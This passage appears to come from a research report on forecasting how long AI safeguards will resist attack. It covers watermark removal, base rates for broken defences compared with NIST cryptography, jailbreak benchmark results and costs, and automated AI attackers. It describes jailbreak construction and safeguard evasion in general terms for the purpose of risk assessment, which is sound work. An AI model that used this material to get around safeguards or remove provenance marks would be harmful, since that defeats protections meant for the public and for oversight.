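The second assumption is more doubtful. If a question has only one good answer, the attacker has no other answer to move to, but the model also has no choices in which to hide a mark. A harder case is a task with many good answers that small edits cannot connect, such as a program that stops working if anyone changes one part alone. A model could still mark its choice among whole programs, while an attacker making small changes could not get from one working program to another. The theorem also sets no practical limit on how many changes the attacker needs. For pictures,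 100 accepted changes were enough, but nobody has worked out the number for every kind of content.

The definition of quality sets a further limit, because the new essay has to deserve the same grade but may say something different. That would suit a student, but not someone who wants to pass off one particular picture as a photograph.

### What the theorem does to a forecast

With most safeguards, a forecaster doesn't know whether a break exists. Suppose one scheme in five is sound, and attackers break each flawed one with a probability of 50% a year. After three years without a break, the chance that a surviving scheme is sound rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of a break in the fourth year is only 17%. If a theorem rules out sound schemes, that chance is still 50%. Years without a break may then be evidence that removing the watermark is harder than people thought, but not that it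 is impossible.

A forecaster who accepts the two assumptions should therefore assume that a break almost certainly exists and estimate only its cost and date. For SynthID on pictures, the cost already looks low. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, and say their main goal was to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. Cao and colleagues' faster attack takes half a second per picture. If a rented processor costs $2.50 an hour, attacking a hundred pictures costs about 3.5 cents, not counting the cost of training the tool.

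When a watermark is broken seems to depend largely on when somebody tries to break it. One of the eight attacks that defeated SynthID dates from 2024 and takes about a second or less per picture, but this test of it appeared only in 2026. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2008) describes a much older example, a contest in the winter of 2005–06 to remove a secret mark from three pictures. After a month nobody had succeeded on all three, and the organisers complained that too few good hackers had entered.

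### The case for marking ordinary content

Developers reply that a watermark can be useful even if determined people can remove it, because most people never try. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents SynthID as one layer among several. Signed metadata can hold more detail about a picture's origin, but a watermark may survive a screenshot, which destroys the metadata. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker marks have uses, such as keeping AI output out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

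There is good evidence that watermarks survive ordinary handling. Cao and colleagues tested eight research watermarks by applying noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast to marked pictures. On average, the detectors still read between 90% and 95% of the hidden bits correctly, although two older schemes did badly on some of the changes. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) likewise found SynthID robust, but concluded that it does not solve the problem of misinformation. Google trusts the hidden mark enough that it made its visible one optional in August, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*.

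There is much less evidence that marking changes what people believe or do. Google's figure of 100 billion is the number of marks it has applied, and doesn't measure how often anyone checks for a mark or acts on the result.

A missing mark is also weak evidence that a picture did not come from AI. Suppose half of the pictures on a website come from AI, and 60% of those carry a mark that the detector can find. Of 1,000 pictures, 700 show no mark, and 200 of these come from AI. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture came from AI from 50% to 29%. The chance falls much less for a picture made to deceive, because its maker had a reason to remove the mark or use a model without one.

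## Choosing which past defences to compare with

Between about 70% and 100% of past defences for image classifiers, language models, open-weight models and AI output have failed, depending on the record and on what counts as a break. To choose a base rate for a new safeguard, a forecaster has to decide which past defences resemble it. That decision can change the forecast more than anything the forecaster learns about the safeguard itself.

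### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite decisions about whether he should live there.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis. This is a sensible start, but a narrower class contains fewer cases, and there may be no records of people who belong to both groups. The rule also doesn't specify how many cases make a statistic reliable.

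Philosophers mostly treated this as a weakness only of the theory that defines probabilities as frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main theories have the same problem, except for versions too empty to guide decisions. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith then has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" chance. Hájek concedes that Smith still doesn't know which figure to act on.

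More data would help a forecaster choose a class, but could not prove that the choice was right for a single case. For that, the forecaster would need to know that no further way of dividing the class changes the rate. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody can verify this with finite data and computation. Statistics are more useful to someone who makes many predictions. For example, a testing body that forecasts the survival of fifty safeguards can check later whether its way of choosing classes worked on average.

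### One monitor in three classes

Fable 5's safeguard is an activation monitor on a hosted model, backed by a second classifier. At least three classes of past cases are relevant to whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak for it.

One class contains defences that work in a similar way, namely other activation monitors and circuit breakers. Nearly all failed once researchers designed attacks against them, but the strongest attacks required the model's weights, which users of Fable 5 do not have.

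Another class is hosted models that attackers can reach in the same way. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 jailbreaks against four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 can't serve as a comparison for itself, which leaves two failures among three models. The failure rate against determined attackers is probably higher, because the team left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies.

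The last class contains Anthropic's earlier systems. Before Fable 5, the company had tested four versions of its classifiers. Attackers found universal jailbreaks for three of them, counting those that experts found outside the bounty programme.

| Class | What the cases share with Fable 5's monitor | Failed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation-level defences under adaptive attack | Mechanism | Nearly all | Attackers often had the weights |
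| Other hosted models tested by Timm and colleagues | Attacker's access | 2 of 3 | Fixed attacks only |
| Anthropic's earlier classifiers | Developer, access and much of the design | 3 of 4 | Tested on weapons, not hacking |

The two narrower classes fit better but contain very few cases. With two failures in three cases, a standard 95% interval for the underlying failure rate runs from 9% to 99%. With twelve failures in twelve, as in the October 2025 re-test of language-model defences, it runs from 74% to 100%. A forecaster who uses Reichenbach's rule to choose the best-fitting class may therefore have almost no information.

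The definition of a break can matter even more than the class of defences. Franco (2026) and Timm and colleagues both tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco counted single harmful answers, found 1,620 from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, and called the best frontier models "reliably breakable". Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks and found none for either model. The base rate of breaks for these two models is therefore 100% by Franco's definition and 0% by Timm and colleagues' definition.

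Even when the definition stays the same, the rate depends on who does the testing. Timm and colleagues' fixed attacks failed on two of four models, while specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every frontier model they had tested by the time of *State of Jailbreaks*. Fable 5 later withstood two days of the institute's testing, so a forecaster who compares it with those earlier models, all of which failed, could still have some reason to expect it to do better.

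### Biases in the record

A well-chosen class can still give a misleading rate, because researchers decide which defences to attack and which results to publish.

If attackers mostly target defences that look weak, the break rate among tested defences will be higher than among all defences. Famous defences attract more attackers, so somebody is more likely to find and publish any flaws they have. This raises the number of known breaks without making the defences any weaker. A record of famous defences is a fair comparison for a safeguard that will also be famous, but it will predict too many public breaks for an obscure one.

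Researchers also tend not to publish failed attacks. Suppose they attack 20 defences and break 12, then write up all 12 successes but only 2 of the 8 failures. Readers will see 12 breaks in 14 attempts, or 86%, when the true figure was 60%. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by publishing every result.

A forecaster who counts defences that no outsider has tested as unbroken will get a lower break rate. If outsiders test 20 of 100 published defences and break 18, the break rate is 90% among tested defences and 18% among published ones. The share of all 100 that somebody could break is at least 18% and might be close to 100%.

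If ten papers use the same idea, they raise the failure rate when the idea is bad and lower it when the idea is good. Either way, the record looks larger than it is, because a single discovery about the idea can decide all ten results.

| Feature of the record | Effect on the measured break rate |
|---|---|
| Researchers pick weak-looking targets | Too high |
| Researchers pick famous targets | Too high for obscure safeguards |
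| Failed attacks stay unpublished | Too high |
| Successful attacks stay secret | Too low |
| Untested defences count as unbroken | Too low |
| Several papers share one idea | Either way, with too much confidence |

The image-classifier record gives a rough idea of how much the choice of targets affects the base rate. In the two rounds where testers had little choice of target, 17 of 19 defences fell short, compared with all 22 in the two rounds where testers chose targets for variety. The difference is about ten percentage points, and some of it may have other causes, since the two pairs of rounds cover different years. Selective targeting therefore probably does not explain why the base rate is so high.

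### Cryptography as a rival class

Cryptographers have been proposing and breaking systems for much longer than AI researchers have, sometimes in competitions where the full list of entries is public from the start. A complete list removes the problem of choosing targets, though attackers may still spend more time on some entries than others.

In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 designs for encryption and digital signatures that were meant to withstand quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how many had known breaks by 1 November 2023. Bernstein helped design some of the 69 and is a persistent critic of NIST, but he published his data and counting rules.

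NIST required every design to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher. Bernstein called a design broken if a published attack on its smallest version was clearly easier than breaking AES-128. He counted unclear cases as unbroken, so the true break rates may be much higher. The last column below includes only attacks that researchers had demonstrated, leaving out those whose difficulty had only been estimated.

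| Group | Designs | Known broken | Demonstrated attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round designs | 69 | 33 (48%) | 20 (29%) |
| Not broken by the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) | 6 (13%) |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Unbroken but not selected | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

(NIST also admitted two redesigned systems to the second round, which Bernstein left out because they were not among the original 69.)

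Surviving the first round was good evidence of strength. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 designs, or 30%, in a little over a year. They then took almost five years to break 12 of the 48 survivors, which is about 6% a year. The first round had removed the designs with flaws that experts could find quickly, so a larger share of the survivors were sound.

It also contained designs with flaws that took longer to find. The best-known example is SIKE, which was based on an idea from 2011 and reached the fourth round of NIST's competition. A few weeks later, in 2022, two teams independently published fast attacks, one of which broke a version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Rainbow, whose design dated from 2005, also fell in 2022, to an attack that took a weekend on a laptop. A year of review would have caught neither flaw, and reviewers had to divide that year among 69 designs.

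Bernstein also points out that nobody selects a design already known to be broken, so any list of selected designs has a perfect record on the day of selection. Failures appear only as people develop new attacks. An AI safeguard that has just passed its launch tests is in the same position, and its clean record is partly a result of how the developer decided when to launch.

#### Did NIST choose badly?

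Of the designs that were unbroken when NIST made its selection, 36% of those it selected later failed, compared with 10% of those it rejected. Bernstein calculates a less than 1% chance that random selection would pick at least ten bad designs and that the whole group of 48 would also contain no more than twelve. He suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its approval attracted more attackers to the selected designs.

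The evidence against NIST is weaker than this figure suggests. Given the twelve failures, a random choice of 28 designs would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time. Some of the failures were also related, as Bernstein acknowledges. Four of the selected designs relied on similar mathematics and were broken together, and two others were so similar that their designers merged them. If each of these sets counts as one case, NIST's selection has 6 failures in 24, and a random choice would do at least as badly about 19% of the time, so the result could easily be bad luck. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the designs NIST selected were safer than the others that survived the first round.

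The rate also depends on how a forecaster counts the designs that did not fail. Twelve of NIST's 28 choices relied on lattices, another branch of mathematics, and none had a known break. If those twelve count as one case too, the rate becomes 6 in 13, or 46%. The base rate for the same designs is therefore 25%, 36% or 46%, depending on what counts as a separate idea.

### A survival record for cryptographic ideas

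Bernstein followed one set of designs for six years. Gupta and Rana (2026) covered a longer period in *GAUGE*, using 22 cryptographic ideas dating back to the 1970s, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers and particular hash functions (methods for turning a file into a short fingerprint). By 2025, ten had been broken, at ages from 6 to 22 years, and twelve had not. Gupta and Rana used these ages to draw a survival curve, which estimates the share of ideas still unbroken at each age. It falls to 45% at 22 years, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 77%.

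The interval is wide because few cases are that old. Only seven of the 22 ideas were still unbroken and under observation just before age 22, so one more break would lower the curve by several percentage points. The cases are also not independent, since related attacks broke two hash functions, MD4 and MD5, in 2004, and another family of attacks broke two signature schemes. Gupta and Rana say that ten breaks are too few for statistical power.

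The date chosen for a single break can also have a large effect. In the data, the hash function SHA-1 counts as broken in 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. But in 2005 cryptographers had already published an attack that needed less computation than SHA-1 was designed to require, which would have been enough for Bernstein to call it broken. If 2005 is used instead, the survival curve falls below 50% at 17 years rather than 22.

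A more serious problem for forecasters is that the list has no early failures. None of the ten broken ideas failed before its sixth year, whereas attackers broke 30% of the NIST entries in little more than a year. This is probably because Gupta and Rana collected ideas important enough for people to remember, and an idea that fails within months rarely becomes important. Anyone who used their curve to forecast a safeguard's first year would put the chance of a break at zero.

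Gupta and Rana also differ from Bernstein in counting ideas rather than individual designs. They include one idea based on error-correcting codes, McEliece's from 1978, which is still unbroken. Bernstein counts many code-based designs, several of which failed. An idea can last for decades while most attempts to build something new on it fail. A new AI safeguard is usually more like one of those attempts, so Bernstein's NIST count is the better comparison.

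### How well the comparison fits AI

Cryptographers have two advantages that most developers of AI safeguards lack. First, they can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, such as forge a signature with less work than it takes to find an AES-128 key, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. They still disagree about borderline cases. The designers of Kyber, a system NIST later chose to standardise, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ operations, while NIST required 2¹⁴³. Second, cryptographers have decades of public attacks to learn from. RSA, the encryption method based on factoring, has been under attack for 48 years, while many AI safeguards are replaced within months.

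The failure rate of cryptographic designs could serve as a lower limit for that of AI safeguards. If a quarter of the cryptographic designs that survived a year of expert attack still failed within five years, AI safeguards with vaguer claims and less testing should fail at least as often.

The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because cryptographers call a design broken much more readily. Bernstein counts one design, EMBLEM, as broken because an attack needs about 128 times less computation than NIST requires, although that is still far more than anyone could carry out. A universal jailbreak counts only if it works. Counting only demonstrated attacks is therefore a fairer comparison, and it lowers the rate for first-round survivors from 25% to 13%.

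Someone attacking a cryptographic design also has the full specification and can work in private for years, whereas someone attacking Fable 5 has to go through Anthropic, which can close suspicious accounts and retrain the monitor after a break. A cryptographic standard is much harder to replace once people depend on it. Open-weight models are closer to cryptographic designs than to Fable 5 in this respect.

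Some AI safeguards now receive serious and repeated testing. Paid testers made about 1.7 million attempts on Anthropic's four earlier classifier systems. Timm and colleagues plan to retest models as developers release them, using published definitions, and this should eventually produce something like the NIST record. But most testing so far has lasted days or months, and SIKE shows that testing for so short a time can reveal little about a flaw that takes a new idea to find.

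Cryptography is at present a better guide to the pattern of failures than to their exact rate. The NIST record gives good reason to expect that breaks will be most frequent early on, that safeguards which survive this period will have better prospects but still not be safe, and that similar safeguards will often fail together. The rate is most relevant to AI defences with precise claims, such as certified image classifiers. Even for these defences, a proof does not justify ignoring the record. Bernstein notes that many "provably secure" cryptosystems have failed, and that nobody has collected the figures needed to tell whether they fail less often than others.

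### Rules for choosing

No rule identifies the one correct class, but some choices are easier to defend. Forecasters should first fix their definition of a break, then drop any case that researchers judged by a different definition, unless they can reclassify it under their own. It also helps to choose the classes before looking at how their members fared. Bernstein did something similar when he chose a well-known set of designs and actual selections, which gave him less room to pick groups with interesting results.

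After that, three similarities matter most:

- Mechanism. The past defences should depend on the same thing being difficult for the attacker. Fable 5's monitor depends on attackers being unable to disguise the model's activations, so results for other monitors are more relevant than results for defences that add warnings to a prompt. Several versions of one mechanism should count as less than several independent cases.

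- Attacker access. A defence that failed when attackers had the weights may last much longer when they can only send text. If the weights of a hosted model might leak, the forecast needs a separate figure for that situation.

- Intensity of testing. A safeguard that will face specialists for months should be compared with others that did. Surviving a fixed set of public jailbreaks is a much easier test. An untested defence does not belong in the class as a success.

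Few past cases will match the new safeguard on all three criteria, so a forecaster should report results for two or three classes, with the number of cases in each and the main way those cases differ from the new safeguard. An average would hide how much the results differ, and it would have no clear meaning because the classes involve different attackers.

For Fable 5, such a report would give the rates for all three classes of AI safeguard. It could add that 30% of NIST designs failed in the first round, with a warning that those systems are very different from AI safeguards. These figures cover different amounts of time and effort, so none yet gives the chance of a break by a particular date. If they all support the same decision, the choice of class matters little. Otherwise, the most useful next test is one that shows which class Fable 5 belongs in, such as giving skilled attackers several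 months with text access alone.

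## Measuring how hard the safeguard has been attacked, and who would want to break it

The break rates for Fable 5's three comparison classes come from tests that differ greatly in length and quality. A safeguard fails because somebody finds a way around it, not because it ages, so its chance of lasting another year depends on how much skilled work attackers have already done without breaking it and how much more they are likely to do.

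A forecaster learns more from 15 determined rounds of attack than from a year in which users try once and give up, because persistence alone can change the result. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set three attacking language models against three defending ones in 21 scenarios, with 945 contests in all. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round, but 7.9–16.8% of the time when they could read the replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports similar increases for commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2.2% of single-message attacks and 11.2% of longer ones, while GPT-5.4 failed against 2.7% and 24.7%. On three Amazon models, however, the longer attacks did worse.

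### What to ask about a failed attack

When a developer reports that attackers failed, a forecaster should find out:

- How skilled they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that its outside testers come back launch after launch and build up knowledge of the company's safeguards. They start well ahead of an equally clever newcomer.

- How many hours they spent on this safeguard, in the version people will use. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 over more than a month, but OpenAI does not give their hours, and a month of access may contain a week of work.

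- What they could see. Failure counts for more if the testers had better access than real attackers will have, and success counts for less.

- Whether they adapted the attack to the defence. If not, the result covers only attackers who don't adapt either.

- Whether they worked independently of the authors and of earlier testers. When Jain and colleagues pooled their three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one found alone, for three times as many contests. A second team adds something, but less than its hours suggest if it tries the same ideas.

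- Whether they have broken comparable defences before. The UK AI Security Institute's team has, so its failure would be news. A team that has never broken anything would probably have failed anyway.

Three groups tested GPT-5.6, and their results show how much the answers matter.

| | OpenAI's automated search | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Over 700,000 processor hours | Several rounds, with breaks often found within hours | 1,500 prepared attacks |
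| Access | Developer's own | Filter's reasoning, verdicts and exact policy | Ordinary paid access |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent of the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Universal jailbreaks for hacking | Best one solved 10% of test tasks, then 0% after fixes | Found in every round | None |

At $2 per processor hour, the automated search would have cost about $1.4 million. Yet the institute's specialists seem to have got much further in hours, with jailbreaks that kept the model working through long hacking tasks and appeared to leave its abilities intact. They could also see information about the filter that ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. Specialists with privileged access can therefore break the safeguard. It is much less clear how long they would need without that access,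 and neither the processor hours nor FAR.AI's clean result settles the question.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI's test from July 2026 is still useful because it estimates the cost of a jailbreak and applies the same method to competing models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code sites and online forums. These included 23 ways of framing a harmful request, 21 additions such as an invented persona, 17 ways of disguising the text, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. They can be combined into over 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

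To count as universal, an attack had to pass three successive stages in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. It had to succeed on half of 8 harmful requests in the first stage, half of 24 new requests in the second, and 75% of the full set of 72 in the third.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
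| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The expert used the same building blocks as the random search, but 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. One person's sense of what tends to work therefore raised the rate twelvefold on Grok and roughly 26-fold on Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more often. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five fields, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good guide to where an expert will succeed, at least on models where it has some success.

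The $58 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries one attack at a time, drops the weak ones early and stops at the first success. This was $102 to $206 per field on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a newcomer would spend.

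FAR.AI used the same family of attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer has to deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found attack of this kind reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Other developers already run the necessary defences and have described them publicly. There is no need to forecast survival for a model that fails, because anyone with a few hundred dollars and some patience can break it. If a model passes, we still have to estimate how long it would hold up against better attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the test a floor and warns that a model is not certified secure just because the test found no universal jailbreak.

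### The rule of three

The figure of $14,200 comes from a search that found nothing. Suppose that a share p of the attacks the toolkit can produce are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that n random attacks all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance equal to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

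p ≈ 3/n

If p, the chance that an attack succeeds, were larger than about 3/n, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, the limit on p is 0.3%, or about one attack in 333.

If one in 333 attacks in a pool works, an attacker will need to try 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives the bound in dollars. FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 is about $43 per attack, or 41 cents per request if the attacker runs all 103 requests that the cost model uses to confirm a jailbreak.

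This is a lower bound on the average cost, so some attackers will spend less. If one attack in 333 works, about a quarter of attackers will succeed within their first 100 tries, after spending at most about $4,300. The technical report's statement that an attacker "will have to spend at least" the bound is therefore too strong.

The bound is also the same wherever the random search found nothing, because it reflects how many attacks the team ran. Grok's biology safeguard therefore gets the same $14,200 as Fable 5's. If the team had run 10,000 attacks without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high, even with both models unchanged.

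### What the bound leaves out

The bound is loose even for attacks within the toolkit, because a rate of 0.3% among 100 million possible attacks would still mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks. It doesn't apply to attacks outside the toolkit, because the team drew none from there.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks mainly because of their cost. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no recorded break in the test. The institute's success with GPT-5.6 shows how large the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be.

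The automatic grader is another weakness. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to pass. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. Its misses probably vary a lot between attacks, since ten did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, an older model, but they still make the clean biology results less reassuring than they look.

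Nobody knows the miss rate for the strongest models, because the people checking verdicts found no real successes in the 100 answers they looked at from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the whole procedure would recognise only half of the true universal jailbreaks, the limit becomes 6/n and the average cost falls to $7,100.

Forecasters should be careful about using the rule elsewhere, because it assumes that future attempts come from the same pool as past ones. The rule would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below one in 33,000 for Fable 5's safeguard, based on 100,000 competition attempts. But competitors copy one another and repeat methods that have already failed, and the next attacker may bring a method that none of them tried.

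### AI attackers

AI can now do much of an attacker's work, so a year contains more attack effort than it used to. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real image-classifier defences, and the best agent succeeded against 21% of them. In the July version (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025), a group of agents together broke 37%. The group also broke 87% of a set of simplified defences written as teaching exercises, so messy research code protected some of the real defences more than their design did.

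A year later, in *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents 33 published attacks, a fixed computing budget and a scoring script, then let them write, test and revise their own attacks. Against an open-weight filter from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on 80% of requests about weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best published one. Against a large model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best method raised the success rate from 82% to 100%, although they had developed it on smaller, unrelated models.

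Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning old methods. Agents that started with only one published attack did much worse. This should not reassure a defender, because Tramèr and colleagues also needed no new technique to break the thirteen defences. All of these attacks required the target's weights, so they are more relevant to open-weight models than to Fable 5.

*Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes attacks in plain language. Coding assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, worked out the assumptions behind each one, and wrote messages to exploit them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50–60%. The *Claudini* team argues that automated attack research of this kind should be the minimum for testing any defence, and there seems little reason for a developer who can afford it to do less.

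States already use AI to attack computer systems. Timm and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on an AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. Attackers who use AI have a reason to want models that will not refuse them.

Suppose people spend 200 hours a year attacking a safeguard, and it survives for four years. If AI then lets each of them do five times as much per hour, the safeguard will face the equivalent of 1,000 hours of attack in its fifth year, more than the 800 hours it faced in the first four years combined. A forecaster who counts only years would expect the fifth year to be like the others.

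Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI has trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to discover new strategies by practising against defending models, and plans to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as it is deployed. This may offset much of the attackers' extra effort against a hosted model, because the developer can fix the flaws it finds. The developer of an open-weight model can find flaws just as quickly, but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

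### Who has a reason to attack

Academics mostly attack defences for credit, and they get very little for breaking just one. Carlini and colleagues write that their field does not usually consider this a research contribution, so published attacks tend to break eight or more defences at once. The work can also be tedious. The team found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46. An obscure defence may stay unbroken for years because no one can run its code.

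Bounties attract attention that academic credit doesn't, but less than the size of the prize suggests. Suppose OpenAI's $25,000 bounty for a universal biology jailbreak goes to one winner, and entrants judge their chances correctly and value their time at $100 an hour. Together they will put in no more than about 250 hours, because beyond that the average entrant loses money. Some people enter for fun or reputation, so the real total may well be higher.

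Criminals and armed groups want the output itself. In their article on disclosure, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. States can pay specialists for months and have good reason to keep a working method secret. In its threat model for hacking, OpenAI lists mid-tier states among the groups that lack the skills and resources for the most damaging attacks. These groups have the most to gain from a model that could supply what they lack.

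Far more people want to get round the safeguard simply because it blocks their legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models, and admits that they also hinder legitimate users. A programmer whose security check is blocked has a reason to keep rewording the request until it goes through. Developers can weaken that motive by offering such users approved access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, one of which includes models trained specifically for security work.

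### When an attack is worth trying

A simple model covers most of these motives. Somebody tries an attack when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost, including time, computing and the risk of punishment.

V has to be measured against the attacker's best alternative. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others. If Grok 4.5 can do the job after a $58 search, breaking Fable 5 as well is worth almost nothing. A leading model's safeguard is therefore worth attacking mainly for tasks that less protected models can't do.

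With invented figures, the model gives very different results for a text watermark and for a filter against biological misuse:

| Attacker | p | V | p × V | C | Tries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student using a ready-made watermark remover | 90% | $50 | $45 | $1 | Yes |
| Programmer writing the first remover, to sell | 60% | $10,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Bounty hunter with an idea for the biology filter, 15 hours | 10% | $25,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 | Yes |
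| Bounty hunter planning a thorough search, 100 hours | 30% | $25,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 | No |

Removing a watermark is worth little to each person, but many people want to do it and few risk serious punishment. That gives someone a reason to build and sell a removal tool, which then lets everybody else remove watermarks with almost no effort. The seller has to advertise, so the break becomes public. A forecaster should expect a widely used text watermark to be broken soon and openly.

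Hardly anyone wants to get past a biology filter for its own sake. For the few who intend harm, a jailbreak is only one step. OpenAI expects that they would need repeated, tailored help over many stages, and that frequent refusals and account bans would get in the way. A jailbreak's value to them therefore depends on the chance that the whole plan works, which is small for most people. The main attackers are then paid testers and bounty hunters, and the prize in this example is enough to pay for trying a quick idea but too small to pay for a thorough search. A year without a known break may reflect very little effort to find one, so the forecaster needs to know how many hours testers have spent as well as how much time has passed.

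The model is crude because some people break safeguards for fun, and a group that wants mass casualties may not care what the attempt costs or whether its members go to prison. Attackers also misjudge their chances. The model works better for predicting how many people will try than for ruling out an attempt by a particular person.

### Safeguards that have had nothing valuable to protect

A safeguard can look strong for years simply because breaking it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose an attack on a filter costs $5,000 and has a 20% chance of success. If the filter protects a model whose forbidden answers are worth $500, the expected payoff is $100, so no rational attacker tries and the filter's strength goes untested. The developer then puts the same filter on a model that can find software flaws worth $100,000. The expected payoff rises to $20,000, and attackers start work on the day of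 release, even though the filter is no weaker than before.

A forecaster should therefore ask what the safeguard was protecting while it survived. Survival on a less capable model still counts as evidence if paid testers attacked the safeguard in earnest, because their reward didn't depend on what the model could do, but survival under ordinary use counts for much less.

A break can also lose value over time, because there is little reason to break a model once less protected models can do the same things. This would tend to concentrate attacks in the first months after a release, when no alternative can match the model. Cheaper AI attackers have the opposite effect because they make older targets affordable to attack, and it isn't yet clear which effect is larger.

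### Breaks that nobody publishes

The incentives that affect who attacks a safeguard also affect who publishes a successful attack. A thief or a state that publishes a working method loses it once the developer repairs the flaw, and a bounty hunter may have agreed to stay silent. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote the terms of Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, which forbid participants to disclose any finding without permission, including flaws the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

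People without such an agreement may get no further. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished rules, and have a motive to rate them as minor. As a result, a break can be missing from the record even if no one tried to hide it.

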